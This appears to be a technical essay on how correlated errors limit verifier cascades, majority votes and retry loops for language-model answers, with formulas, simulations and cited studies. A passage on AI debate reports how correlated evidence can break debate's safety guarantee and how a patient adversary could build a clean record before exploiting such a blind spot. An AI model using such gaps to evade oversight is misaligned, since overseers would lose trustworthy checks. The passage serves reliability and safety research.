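Majority voting also has a limit, but a different kind of error causes it. In Condorcet's jury theorem, the classical result, voters choose between two options, vote independently and are each right more than half the time. The probability that the majority is right then approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Spiekermann and Dietrich call this conclusion "more than dubious" because it implies that large modern democracies are practically infallible when they decide between two alternatives by simple majority.

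Aksu replaces independence with a weaker assumption. Let S stand for everything the voters share on a given question, such as its difficulty, their common training or a misleading source. Given S, each voter is right with probability p(S), independently of the others. With many voters, the share of correct votes settles near p(S), so the majority is almost certainly right if p(S) is above one half and almost certainly wrong if it is below. Leaving aside the case where p(S) is exactly one half, the probability of a wrong majority therefore approaches the probability that p(S) is below one half, and adding more voters of the same kind cannot lower this limit.

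Correlation alone does not create the floor. Compare two committees whose members are right 75% of the time on average:

- In committee A, each member is right with probability 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.6 on the other half.
- In committee B, each member is right with probability 0.8 on nine tenths of the questions and 0.3 on the remaining tenth.

The variance of p(S) is 0.0225 in both, so the correlation between two members' votes is also the same, 0.12. With three members, A's majority is wrong on 19.0% of questions and B's on 17.2%. With 101 members, A is wrong on about 1% and B on 10%. As the committees grow, A's error rate falls to zero because its members are better than chance on every question, but B's levels off at 10% because most of its members are wrong on a tenth of the questions. The effective number of votes depends only on the correlation and the committee size, so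 it is the same for both and can't be used to tell them apart.

Whether there is a floor can therefore depend on the choice of model. Aksu's simulations use a Gaussian copula, in which each vote depends on a shared and a private random score, both normally distributed. The shared score can be arbitrarily bad, so p(S) sometimes falls below one half and the floor is positive at any positive correlation. For voters who are right 75% of the time, the floor is about 1.6% if the correlation between voters' scores is 0.1 and 11% if it is 0.3. These floors depend on how often the model produces very bad shared scores, and measuring the average correlation does not test that.

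A majority vote among many verifiers accepts almost every wrong answer with α above one half, whereas a cascade, which requires every verifier to accept, eventually rejects every wrong answer with α below 1. In the earlier batch of faulty median functions, the vote would reject the half with α = 0.05 and accept the half with α = 0.55, so reliability would rise from 50% to at most 66.7%. A cascade of ten gates reached 99.87%, although it would lose more correct answers than a majority vote if β were below 1.

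(A system that chooses among several models' answers has yet another limit, because it cannot choose a correct answer when every model is wrong.)

### Redundant evidence in AI debate

AI debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AIs argue about an answer, and a person judges only small parts of the argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a version in which one AI, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims and the other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. They proved that an honest prover can win if it can answer the subclaims and the argument is stable, meaning small changes in those probabilities have little effect on the conclusion.

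One way to make an argument stable is to gather several pieces of evidence for each question a person would have to judge, and take a majority vote. This works only if each piece points to the right answer with high probability, even given what the other pieces indicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that the protocol cannot check this condition, and that safety depends on it whenever the debate uses the vote, because otherwise the vote may not give the same result as the original argument.

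A 2026 forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, works out what could happen if the condition fails. Suppose each piece of evidence has a 1% chance of being misleading. If the pieces err independently, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time and a majority of five about 0.001%. If instead all the pieces rest on the same assumption, which has a 1% chance of being false, and are otherwise reliable, the majority is wrong 1% of the time, however many pieces there are. If evidence for several subclaims rests on that assumption, a single failure can corrupt all of them.

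This part of the argument is correct. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because once we know that one piece is misleading, the others are certain to be misleading too, which violates the theorem's condition. The post also makes this point.

A partial blind spot can do more harm than this all-or-nothing one, although the author argues that the all-or-nothing case is the worst for any given correlation. For a large body of evidence, let q be the probability that a piece is misleading on a given question. The majority fails when q is above one half. Since q averages δ across questions, it can be above one half on at most 2δ of them. A blind spot comes close to that limit if it makes slightly more than half of the evidence misleading on nearly 2δ of the questions. With δ = 1%, the majority then fails almost 2% of the time, almost twice as often as a single piece of evidence. The correlation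 here is only about one half. At full correlation, where all the pieces fail together, the failure rate is 1%.

The post's bound comes from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity with known variance can exceed its mean by a given amount. The author calls the bound tight, but this is true only up to a correlation of about one half. With δ = 1%, the bound at full correlation allows a failure rate of nearly 4%, while the true rate is 1%. At low correlations, the bound is more reassuring than the post suggests. The author warns that a slight correlation can cap the effective number of votes at 100, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.01. At that correlation, the bound limits the failure rate of a majority vote with very many voters to about 0.04%.

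Requiring unanimity would protect against a blind spot that makes just over half of the evidence misleading, because some of the rest would almost certainly contradict it. It would not protect against a blind spot that makes all of the evidence misleading, which is again the case α = 1.

A judge who already knew the answers to some questions could distinguish the correlated evidence from independent evidence by checking pieces in pairs, although the author claims that no available check could do so. Checking pieces one at a time would reveal no difference, but with δ = 1%, two pieces that share the blind spot are both misleading on one question in 100, while two independent pieces are both misleading on one in 10,000. The theorem requires much lower error rates, at most ε/4n, where n is the length of the input and ε sets the tolerance for error. If ε is 0.1 and n is 1,000, a blind spot at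 that rate affects one question in 40,000, so a judge would need a very large set of known answers to find it.

The post suggests estimating the correlation from past debates and withdrawing the guarantee when the Cantelli bound is too high. It acknowledges that this needs a long record of debates, and that a patient adversary could build a clean record before exploiting the blind spot.

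## Theory: false rejections and repeated attempts

So far, every correct answer has had the same chance of passing a gate, usually 1. Real verifiers reject some correct answers much more often than others. A verifier that compares printed output with an expected "3" will reject a correct median function that prints "3.0", and so will every other verifier that makes the same comparison. Language models that grade mathematics make similar errors. The three best judges in *SLMJury* (2026) sometimes rejected correct competition solutions for using uncommon notation or a non-standard derivation.

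β can also differ sharply between tasks. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, had 19 language models write checking programs for 222 tasks and ran the programs on hidden test cases. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. For nine models, the records show where the false rejections occurred: 88% to 96% came from programs that rejected every test case for their task, valid or not. In one banking task, a program's list of permitted tools left out a harmless query that the valid solutions used, so it rejected all nine of them.

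A verifier with a low β can still be strong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that one language-model verifier accepted 83.8% of correct answers and 33.6% of wrong ones on MATH-500, which gives a Λ of about 2.5. The scoring model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 60.8% of correct answers but 2.0% of wrong ones, for a Λ of about 30. The wrong answers it was tested on were deliberately corrupted solutions, which may be easier to spot than a generator's own errors. In a long cascade, however, how β varies matters more than its average.

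### The two-sided formula

Han gives each correct answer its own β, drawn from a distribution H, just as each wrong answer has its own α. A correct answer passes k gates with probability βᵏ. Let hₖ be the mean of βᵏ over the generator's correct answers. Bayes' rule then gives

ℓₖ = ℓ₀ + ln hₖ − ln mₖ

or, as a probability,

rₖ = r₀hₖ / [r₀hₖ + (1 − r₀)mₖ]

If α and β are both constant, this reduces to the Odds Law. If they vary, the correct and wrong answers that survive each gate are increasingly those that gates are likely to accept. The next gate raises reliability only if it accepts a larger share of the surviving correct answers than of the surviving wrong ones. An average Λ above 1 guarantees this only for the first gate.

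The Odds Law is also no longer an upper bound. Suppose that every wrong answer has α = 0.3, while half of the correct answers have β = 1 and half have β = 1/3. Two gates then keep 55.6% of correct answers, compared with 44.4% if every correct answer had the average β of 2/3. Starting from 50%, reliability reaches 86.1% with the mixed β values and 83.2% with the uniform one. Variation in β helps because the first gate removes many of the low-β answers, so the second gate rejects a smaller share of the correct answers that remain.

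### Three long-run outcomes

When the density of α near 1 behaves like (1 − α)ᵇ⁻¹, mₖ falls like k⁻ᵇ. The same argument applies to correct answers. If the density of β near 1 behaves like (1 − β) to the power b′ − 1, then hₖ falls like k to the power −b′. Substituting both into the formula gives, for large k,

ℓₖ ≈ constant + (b − b′) ln k

The long-run outcome therefore depends on which exponent is larger:

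- If b > b′, more gates eventually help, and reliability approaches 1.
- If b = b′, reliability levels off below 1.
- If b < b′, more gates eventually do harm, and reliability approaches 0.

A large b′ means that few correct answers almost always pass, just as a large b means that few errors are nearly undetectable. If b′ is larger than b, the number of correct answers that survive a long cascade falls toward zero faster than the number of wrong ones.

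The averages do not determine the outcome. The table uses the same errors as the earlier ten-gate example (a = 0.7, b ≈ 1.63) and an initial reliability of 0.5. The three distributions of β all have a mean of 2/3, so Λ at the first gate is 2.2 in every column.

| Gates passed | β ~ Beta(2, 1), b′ = 1 | β ~ Beta(3.27, 1.63), b′ = b | β ~ Beta(8, 4), b′ = 4 | Constant α and β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
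| 1 | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.853 | 0.829 | 0.787 | 0.982 |
| 10 | 0.901 | 0.861 | 0.751 | 0.9997 |
| 20 | 0.935 | 0.878 | 0.623 | 0.9999999 |
| Long-run limit | 1 | 0.897 | 0 | 1 |

The Beta(8, 4) column is Han's own example. Reliability peaks at 78.7% with five gates and falls to 62.3% by twenty. Of 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, 181 correct and 49 wrong answers pass five gates, but about 10 correct and 6 wrong pass twenty. With 30 gates, an accepted answer is slightly less likely to be correct than an unchecked one.

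The turning point comes where gates accept both kinds of survivor equally often. After j gates, the surviving correct answers follow Beta(a′ + j, b′) and the surviving errors follow Beta(a + j, b). Setting their means equal and solving for j gives Han's crossover,

k† = (ab′ − a′b) / (b − b′)

which is about 4.3 here. The fifth gate accepts 75.0% of the correct answers that reach it and 74.2% of the wrong ones, so it still helps a little. The sixth accepts 76.5% and 77.7%, so it does harm. This optimum has nothing to do with the price of a gate, and it would be the same if gates were free.

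Requiring every gate to accept is part of the problem. In the same model, an answer that exactly 15 of 20 gates accept is 82.8% likely to be correct, compared with 62.3% for an answer that all 20 accept. Nearly undetectable errors typically pass every gate, whereas most correct answers receive a few rejections. With verifiers like these, a rule that tolerates some rejections would return more reliable answers.

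Han notes that a constant β below 1 is the harshest case when α extends up to 1. Every gate then discards the same share of correct answers, while the surviving errors become harder to catch. With β = 0.8 and the same errors as before, reliability peaks at 87.3% after six gates and falls to 64.5% after twenty. Finding that β is steady therefore does not mean that more gates will help.

As with the one-sided power law, the outcome depends on values of α and β that are hard to observe. If the largest α is below the largest β, enough gates will always help. In the earlier batch of median functions, where α is 0.05 or 0.55, a constant β of 0.8 means that each late gate multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.55, or about 1.45. Han's evidence that harmful cascades occur in practice is weak. It comes from experiments in which language models became less accurate after revising their own answers, but revision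 can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, which a gate cannot do.

### Answers that always pass

The formula for the ceiling also changes. Let w be the blind-spot mass, as before, and let v be the share of correct answers that every gate always accepts. As k grows, mₖ falls to w and hₖ falls to v, so reliability approaches

r∞ = r₀v / [r₀v + (1 − r₀)w]

With r₀ = 0.5 and w = 0.1, the limit is 90.9% if every correct answer always passes, 85.7% if 60% of them do, and 33.3% if only 5% do. A very long cascade therefore improves on the generator only if v is larger than w.

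A cascade's reliability can temporarily exceed this limit, which Han calls a ceiling. Suppose v = 0.6 and w = 0.1, the other correct answers have β = 0.9, and the other errors have α = 0.3. Reliability rises to 89.1% after five gates because the gates remove most detectable errors quickly. It then falls towards 85.7% as later gates slowly remove the remaining vulnerable correct answers.

### Regenerating until an answer passes

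Han argues that false rejections in a retry loop "cost throughput, not precision", and that the simpler one-sided formulas therefore still describe how reliable the loop's output is. This is true only in special cases.

Take one question and a generator whose attempts are independent. Each attempt produces an accepted correct answer with probability A = r₀hₖ and an accepted wrong answer with probability W = (1 − r₀)mₖ. Otherwise the loop tries again. The probability that the first accepted answer is correct is

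A + (1 − A − W)A + (1 − A − W)²A + … = A / (A + W)

which is exactly the two-sided rₖ. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derive the same result for a single verifier, along with the average number of attempts, 1/(A + W).

False rejections therefore lower precision as well as throughput, because each time a gate rejects a correct answer, the generator gets another chance to produce a wrong one that passes. In Han's numbers, reliability is 0.690 with one gate and 0.787 with five, compared with 0.769 and 0.953 if β were 1. With five gates, the loop needs 8.7 attempts on average, compared with 1.9 if β were 1. With twenty gates, it needs about 119 attempts to deliver an answer that is 62.3% likely to be correct.

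The loop in the opening five-gate example reached the cascade's full reliability of 0.9992, but that figure already included the effect of false rejections (β = 0.8). With the same α and no false rejections, the reliability would have been 0.9997.

In the worst case, false rejections reduce precision to zero. Suppose a verifier wrongly takes the median of an even-length list to be the lower of the two middle elements. It rejects every correct function, and the loop continues until the generator makes the same mistake. Han's remark does hold if gates never accept a wrong answer, as with a sound proof checker. It also holds for the programs in VerifierBench that reject everything, since a loop with one of them never returns anything.

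Some verifiers give a score, and raising the score needed to pass makes them stricter. Dorner and colleagues show that the loop's accuracy then depends on the ratio of true to false acceptances at the chosen threshold. They also prove that accuracy at lenient thresholds does not determine accuracy at strict ones. Two verifiers can perform identically when the loop needs only a few attempts, yet at stricter thresholds one may improve no further while the other reaches near-perfect accuracy. Two verifiers diverged in this way in experiments on a grade-school mathematics question. Adding gates also makes a check stricter, so the accuracy of a short cascade may not predict that of a long one.

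All these formulas assume that attempts are independent once the question is fixed. Repeated sampling from one model fits this assumption, but a loop that shows the generator why its last answer failed does not, because the generator's accuracy and kinds of error may change between attempts.

### When questions differ in difficulty

The calculation for one question does not apply directly to a set of questions. Suppose a generator is right 90% of the time on 500 easy questions and 10% of the time on 500 hard ones, and a single gate has α = 0.3 and β = 1.

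| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct first attempts accepted | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Wrong first attempts accepted | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Reliability of accepted first attempts | 96.8% | 27.0% | 76.9% |
| Reliability if every question is retried until something passes | 96.8% | 27.0% | 61.9% |

The pooled formula with r₀ = 0.5 gives a reliability of 76.9%, which is correct for first attempts that pass. But 465 of those 650 answers are to easy questions. If the loop retries until every question has an answer, half of the answers are to hard questions, and overall reliability drops to 61.9% even though the gate is no worse on any question.

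When all questions share the same α and β, with α below β, reliability with retries cannot exceed the pooled figure. Reliability after a gate is a concave function of initial accuracy, so its average over questions is at most its value at the average accuracy. Adding gates shrinks the gap in percentage points but not in relative terms. With five independent gates, the pooled formula would give 99.8% and retries would give 98.9%, leaving more than four times as many failures.

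Questions that the generator can never solve also limit reliability. If a wrong answer has any chance of passing, an unlimited loop will eventually return one for each of these questions. If they make up 5% of the total, reliability cannot exceed 95%, however many gates there are. Such questions can be fairly common. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never solved 44 of 128 MATH problems.

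Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, built a similar model from measurements of Llama 3.1 8B on programming problems. They classed 58% of the problems as easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accepted all correct programs and 25% of wrong ones. With these values, 83.5% of accepted first attempts are correct, but unlimited retries lower this share to 71.6%.

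A rejection is evidence that the problem is hard. In this model, one rejection raises the probability that the problem is hard from 42% to 83%, and two raise it to 97%. Programs accepted on the first attempt are correct 83.5% of the time, those accepted on the second 58.0%, and those accepted on the third 41.8%. Stopping early can therefore be better even if further attempts use no resources. If the harm from returning a wrong program equals the benefit from returning a correct one, the best policy is to stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice the benefit, the best policy is to stop after one attempt, and if it is ten times the benefit, the best policy is to make no attempts.

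### Choosing among accepted candidates

A system can also generate N candidates at once and return one of those that the verifier accepts. In the planning method SPLIT, Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted candidates and counts it as a failure if there are none. For one question and one generator, the probability of returning a correct answer is

S_N = [A / (A + W)] × [1 − (1 − A − W)ᴺ]

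where A and W are again the probabilities that a candidate is correct and accepted or wrong and accepted. The second factor is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one candidate. The first is the precision of an accepted candidate, and S_N approaches it as N grows but cannot exceed it.

The proof uses the fact that picking at random among the accepted candidates is equivalent to shuffling all N and taking the first accepted one. Generating N candidates in parallel therefore succeeds exactly as often as a retry loop that gives up after N attempts, although the loop can save money by stopping early.

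On a hard question from the table above, A = 0.1 and W = 0.27. The probability of returning a correct answer is 10% with one candidate, 22.8% with four and 27.0% with sixteen, and further candidates barely raise it. With sixteen candidates, there is an 81.5% chance that at least one is correct, so more than half the time the system has a correct answer available but returns a wrong one.

The shuffling argument also covers several generators. Let generator i supply nᵢ candidates, and let sᵢ = Aᵢ + Wᵢ be the probability that the verifier accepts one of them. Give every candidate a random arrival time u between 0 and 1, and return the first accepted one to arrive. A correct candidate wins if the verifier accepts it and has accepted no earlier arrival, so

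S = ∫₀¹ Σᵢ nᵢAᵢ(1 − sᵢu)^(nᵢ − 1) Πⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − sⱼu)^(nⱼ) du

This formula also applies to one question at a time, so a forecast for many questions must average the formula's results rather than its inputs. On GPQA's science questions, Iyengar found that using judges' average error rates for every question roughly doubled the predicted benefit of extra judge calls.

### Do errors cluster by question?

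Retries would be even riskier if a verifier's error rates also varied by question, because any unusual rates for a question would apply to every attempt at it. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, looked for such clustering in data from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This training method samples several answers to one prompt, scores each with a verifier and rewards those that score above the group's average. Averaging over the group should reduce the effect of the verifier's mistakes if they are independent, but not if they affect the whole group together.

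Xin had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, generate eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics prompts. Rule-based verifiers compared the final answers with reference answers. Their rules ranged from requiring an exact text match to treating equivalent fractions, percentages and decimals as equal. The correlation between verifier errors on two answers to the same prompt was 0.530 (95% confidence interval 0.500 to 0.560). By the usual formula, 8/(1 + 7 × 0.530), eight answers to the same prompt give about as much information about the verifier's errors as 1.7 independent answers.

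The clustering depended on the form of the answer. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions, 0.66 for intervals and 0.69 for square roots. A partial run with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave an overall correlation of 0.657. That run covered only 6,500 groups and used a compressed version of the model, so it is weak evidence that clustering increases as the generator becomes more capable.

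Unlike ρᵥ, this correlation compares one verifier's errors on different answers to the same prompt. It can be high even if the errors are independent once the prompt is fixed. For example, if a verifier erred independently with probability 55% on each answer to a tenth of the prompts, and never on answers to the rest, the correlation would be 0.52. Xin makes the same point and does not try to separate the effect of prompt difficulty from the effect of a shared answer form.

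Another weakness is that the correlation is calculated only from the rule-based verdicts and reference answers. Human annotators labelled 5,556 of the answers, but the calculation does not use those labels, so there is no independent check on which verdicts were mistaken.

For a retry loop, why errors cluster on particular prompts matters less than how strongly they cluster. If a verifier errs on half of the answers to a prompt, every new attempt at that prompt faces the same error rate, even if the errors are independent given the prompt. The single-question formula still applies, but it needs that prompt's own α and β, which can't be determined from an average over all prompts.

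## Simulation: estimating shared errors from repeated verdicts

A single verdict says little about an answer's α. A verifier that accepts a faulty median function once might accept it every time, or only one time in five. Han proposes to find out by asking again:

1. Run the generator on tasks with known answers and keep its wrong answers.
2. Ask the verifier about each wrong answer R times.
3. For each answer, count the acceptances, X.

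The wrong answers must come from the generator under study, since a verifier's error rates differ between generators. The verifier must sample a new output each time, without seeing its earlier verdicts. Applying the same steps to correct answers measures how β varies.

### From counts to correlation

For an answer with a given α, X follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in R tosses of a biased coin. The cascade formulas need mₖ, the mean of αᵏ. The simple estimate, the average of (X/R)ᵏ, is too high for k ≥ 2 because it includes chance variation in X as well as variation in α. For example, if every wrong answer has α = 0.3 and R is 2, the average of (X/2)² is about 0.195 instead of the true m₂ of 0.09, so the estimated correlation would be 0.5 instead of zero.

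Counting sets of verdicts removes the bias. Suppose a verifier accepts an answer on three of five occasions. Five verdicts form ten pairs, and in three of those pairs both verdicts are acceptances, so the estimate of α² is 0.3 (the obvious estimate is 0.36). In general, write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. The estimate of mₖ is then the average over all wrong answers of

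C(X, k) / C(R, k)

Any k verdicts on an answer are all acceptances with probability αᵏ. The fraction above is the share of sets of k verdicts that are all acceptances, so its expected value is also αᵏ, and averaging over answers gives mₖ. The formula works for any k up to R. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) used it for a general version of the problem, with examples such as estimating how the risk of flu varies across a million people from five years of records each.

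Two verdicts per answer give m₁ and m₂, which are all that the earlier formula for ρᵥ needs:

ρᵥ = (m₂ − m₁²) / [m₁(1 − m₁)]

Suppose a verifier judges 1,000 wrong answers twice and accepts 153 both times, 294 once and 553 never. Then m₁ is 0.3, m₂ is 0.153 and ρᵥ is 0.063/0.21, or 0.3.

At these values, the 95% margin on ρᵥ is about ±0.10 with 400 wrong answers and ±0.05 with 1,600. These margins assume the answers are unrelated. If verdicts clustered by prompt as strongly as the errors Xin measured, 4,000 wrong answers from 500 prompts would give only as much precision as about 850 unrelated ones.

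### Fitting a whole distribution

The moment formula stops at k = R, so forecasting a longer cascade takes a guess about the shape of G. Han's simplest choice is the Beta distribution. Averaging the binomial probability of X over a Beta distribution gives the beta-binomial distribution,

P(X = x) = C(R, x) × B(a + x, b + R − x) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes a Beta density integrate to 1. A computer searches for the a and b that make the observed counts most probable, and these two numbers then give mₖ for every k. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar strategy for repeated attempts at a problem. It fits a scaled Beta distribution to success rates from a few attempts per problem, then averages 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over the fit to forecast success with many more attempts.

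A Beta distribution alone never produces a ceiling, whatever the data, although Han lists the ceiling among the outputs of the beta-binomial fit. Finding a ceiling requires adding the blind-spot mass w as a third parameter or dropping the Beta assumption.

The nonparametric fit searches all distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, not just Beta curves, for one that makes the counts most probable. In practice, a program divides the interval into a fine grid (200 values in Iyengar's version, including 0 and 1) and adjusts the weight on each value. This fit can show a spike at α = 1, or two separate groups of errors that a Beta curve would merge.

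*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) measures the error of the maximum likelihood estimate by the earth mover's distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. With many answers and a small number of verdicts, R, on each, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/R, while plotting the observed fractions X/R gives an error proportional to 1/√R. No method beats the 1/R rate by more than a constant factor.

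More answers cannot make up for too few verdicts per answer. Tian and colleagues show that R verdicts per answer give information only about the first R moments of the distribution, even with unlimited answers, and that different distributions can share those moments. Every method has an average error above 1/(4R) on some distribution. For five verdicts, that bound is 0.05.

A small error in earth mover's distance can come with a large error in the ceiling. For a generator that starts at 50%, moving a tenth of the errors from α = 1 to α = 0.97 changes the distribution by an earth mover's distance of only 0.003 but raises the ceiling from 90.9% to 100%.

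### Equal correlations, different ceilings

Two verdicts identify only two moments, so they can't determine the ceiling. The table compares three distributions, each with a mean α of 0.3 and ρᵥ = 0.3. Initial reliability is 0.5, and no gate rejects a correct answer.

| Gates passed | 11.4% of errors at α = 1, the rest at 0.21 | Beta distribution | 58.8% of errors at α = 0.51, the rest at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
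| 1 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| 3 | 0.891 | 0.913 | 0.928 |
| 5 | 0.897 | 0.953 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.898 | 0.982 | 0.9993 |
| Long-run limit | 0.898 | 1 | 1 |

An argument from *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows why the outer columns are the extremes. The product α(α − 0.51)² is never negative, so its average isn't either. Expanding it and substituting the two known moments gives m₃ ≥ 0.078. In the same way, (1 − α)(α − 0.21)² gives m₃ ≤ 0.122. Both limits are attainable, because the first product is zero everywhere on the right-hand distribution and the second is zero everywhere on the left-hand one. A similar argument works for every larger k.

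Two verdicts therefore do say something about the ceiling. The largest blind spot compatible with a given mean and correlation is

w = ρᵥᾱ / (1 − ᾱ + ρᵥᾱ)

which is 0.09/0.79, or 11.4%, in the example. Apart from sampling error, the measurement rules out any ceiling below 89.8%, but it can't tell whether there is a ceiling at all.

A third verdict on each answer would make these three distributions easy to tell apart. Out of 4,000 wrong answers, the verifier would accept about 489, 381 or 312 all three times, depending on the distribution, and chance would shift each count by only about 20.

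### The same two verdicts under majority voting

Liu developed the argument for the case of majority voting, where a model answers a two-choice question several times and its probability of being right varies from question to question. Two calls per question, checked against known answers, identify the mean and correlation of correctness. The accuracy of a three-call vote also depends on the third moment of the success probability, so two calls can only bound that accuracy. If μ is the accuracy of a single call and ρ is the correlation, the gap between the bounds is 2μ(1 − μ)ρ(1 − ρ), which is never more than 12.5 percentage points. The gap can be much wider for a very large vote, because its accuracy depends on the share of questions with a success probability above one half.

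These bounds also apply when verifiers vote on wrong answers, where rejection is the correct vote. With the same measurements as before, a mean α of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3, a majority vote among three verifiers would reject between 69.7% and 78.5% of wrong answers, and one among very many verifiers would reject between 40.6% and 99.4%. Three gates that must all accept would reject between 87.8% and 92.2%, and a cascade of unlimited length between 88.6% and 100%.

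A distribution that is bad for a cascade can be good for a majority vote. The 11.4% blind spot gives a cascade its lowest ceiling but gives a vote of three its best result, because every other error has an α well below one half. With the right-hand distribution in the table, a cascade does well, but a majority vote among many verifiers accepts nearly all the errors with α = 0.51. So even a precise value of ρᵥ isn't enough to choose between the two rules.

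Liu tested the method with three small open models on two tasks: judging whether two questions mean the same thing and whether a sentence answers a question. In two settings, each with 6,144 examples, results from the first two calls implied that a vote of three would gain at least 0.70 and 0.72 percentage points over a single call. Third calls on 1,024 of the examples showed gains of 3.22 and 4.65 points. The guaranteed minimums were correct but low, as expected from bounds that allow for the least favourable distribution.

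The correlation also depended heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's outputs vary. On the duplicate-question task, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 lowered the correlation between two Llama 3.1-8B calls from 0.87 to 0.23, and single-call accuracy from 65.3% to 60.2%. A correlation measured at one temperature may therefore be a poor estimate of the correlation at another.

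### Han's four simulations

Han tested the estimators on simulated verdicts, where the true distribution is known. Each simulation used 4,000 wrong answers.

In the simplest test, the mean α was 0.3, ρᵥ ranged from 0.05 to 0.50, and each answer received ten verdicts. For true ρᵥ values of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.50, the moment formula gave 0.050, 0.291 and 0.502, and the beta-binomial fit gave matching estimates.

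Han then varied the number of verdicts at a true ρᵥ of 0.30. The estimate was 0.274 with two verdicts and almost exactly 0.30 with three or more. The shortfall of 0.026 is about 1.6 standard errors for a sample of this size, so it is ordinary sampling noise and not evidence that using two verdicts biases the estimate. An error this small would rarely change a decision about whether to add more gates.

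The ceiling was much harder to recover. Han tried the two sets of errors described earlier, in which a tenth had α = 1 in the first set and α = 0.97 in the second. With five verdicts per answer, the two sets produced nearly the same counts. Errors with α = 1 would all pass five checks, while about 343 of the 400 errors with α = 0.97 would pass all five and most of the others would pass four. That difference is larger than chance alone would usually produce, but a small change in the assumed distribution of the other errors can account for it. With 50 verdicts, only about 87 of the 400 would pass every check, and the nonparametric fit put 10.0% of the errors at α = 1 in the first set and 0.0% in the second.

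Han's rule of thumb is that R verdicts can't distinguish α = 1 from values within about 1/R of it. Even 50 acceptances in a row don't prove α is exactly 1, since an error with α = 0.999 would pass all 50 checks 95% of the time.

The full design takes 200,000 verifier calls, compared with 8,000 for two verdicts per answer. Checking could instead stop at each answer's first rejection, because the share of answers that survive k checks is an unbiased estimate of mₖ. This would take far fewer calls than the full design. If a tenth of the errors had α = 1 and the rest had α = 0.3, checking each answer up to 50 times would take about 25,000 calls.

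In the last simulation, Han fitted a beta-binomial distribution to eight verdicts per answer and used it to forecast the reliability of cascades of up to 25 gates. The forecast stayed close to the true reliability throughout that range. At five gates, the forecast was 95.4% and the true reliability was 95.3%.

The five-gate figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because eight verdicts are enough to estimate m₅ directly, without assuming a Beta distribution. Only the forecasts beyond eight gates are extrapolations, and they succeeded because Han drew the errors from a Beta distribution.

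Even a small blind spot would make the Beta curve's predictions too low. Suppose that 1% of the errors have α = 1 and the rest follow Han's Beta distribution. In a sample of 400 wrong answers, about four would be blind-spot errors, and about ten others would also pass all eight checks. Four extra answers are too few to notice, but after 25 gates, 1.4% of the surviving answers would be wrong, about three times the share the Beta curve predicts.

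### From simulated to real verdicts

Simulated data also come with perfect labels. In real data, some answers marked wrong will be correct, and a good verifier will accept them every time, which looks the same as a blind spot. If 2% of the supposed errors were actually correct, a verifier with no blind spot would seem to have a ceiling of 98%, starting from 50% accuracy. Checking the answers that a verifier always accepts by hand is worthwhile before concluding that it has a blind spot.

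Simulated verdicts on the same answer are also independent by design. Liu deliberately broke this independence on 128 mathematics problems by storing each reply and using it three times. The first two calls then always agreed, so the method gave a single value for voting accuracy instead of a range. That value was off by up to 0.78 percentage points. In Han's protocol, reusing replies this way would push the estimate of ρᵥ to 1.

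In July 2026, Han said the measurement on real pairs of generators and verifiers was in progress. The closest later test is by Iyengar, who fitted beta-binomial distributions to the verdicts of the eight judges mentioned earlier. Each judge gave one verdict per answer, so the fit measures how much the judges agree, not how consistently one judge repeats its verdict.

For wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, the fitted value of a + b was typically about 14, which implies a correlation of only 0.07. Under the fitted distribution, six or more judges would accept about 21% of the wrong answers, but in fact six or more accepted a third. The fitted distribution therefore underestimates how often nearly every judge accepts a wrong answer, and these errors matter most in a long cascade.

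Iyengar found a similar weakness when forecasting how many software problems a growing pool of AI agents would solve. The data covered 175 systems and 500 problems, 26 of which no system had solved. These problems are like a blind spot because further attempts don't help. Forecasts from 4 to 32 systems had an average error of 3.8 percentage points with a Beta distribution and 2.2 points with the nonparametric fit. The Beta distribution gave too little weight to unsolvable problems. A simple power-law curve did about as well as the nonparametric fit, with an average error of 1.9 points, but it overestimated the share of problems the full pool would solve.

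## Controlled experiments: independently written programs that fail together

Engineers of safety-critical software encountered shared errors decades before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate programmers write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs every version on each input and accepts the majority output as correct. If versions failed independently, two that each fail on one input in 1,000 would fail together on one in a million. The method stayed mostly within safety-critical systems because each extra version cost about as much as the first. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), cheap code from language models has prompted new experiments.

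### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

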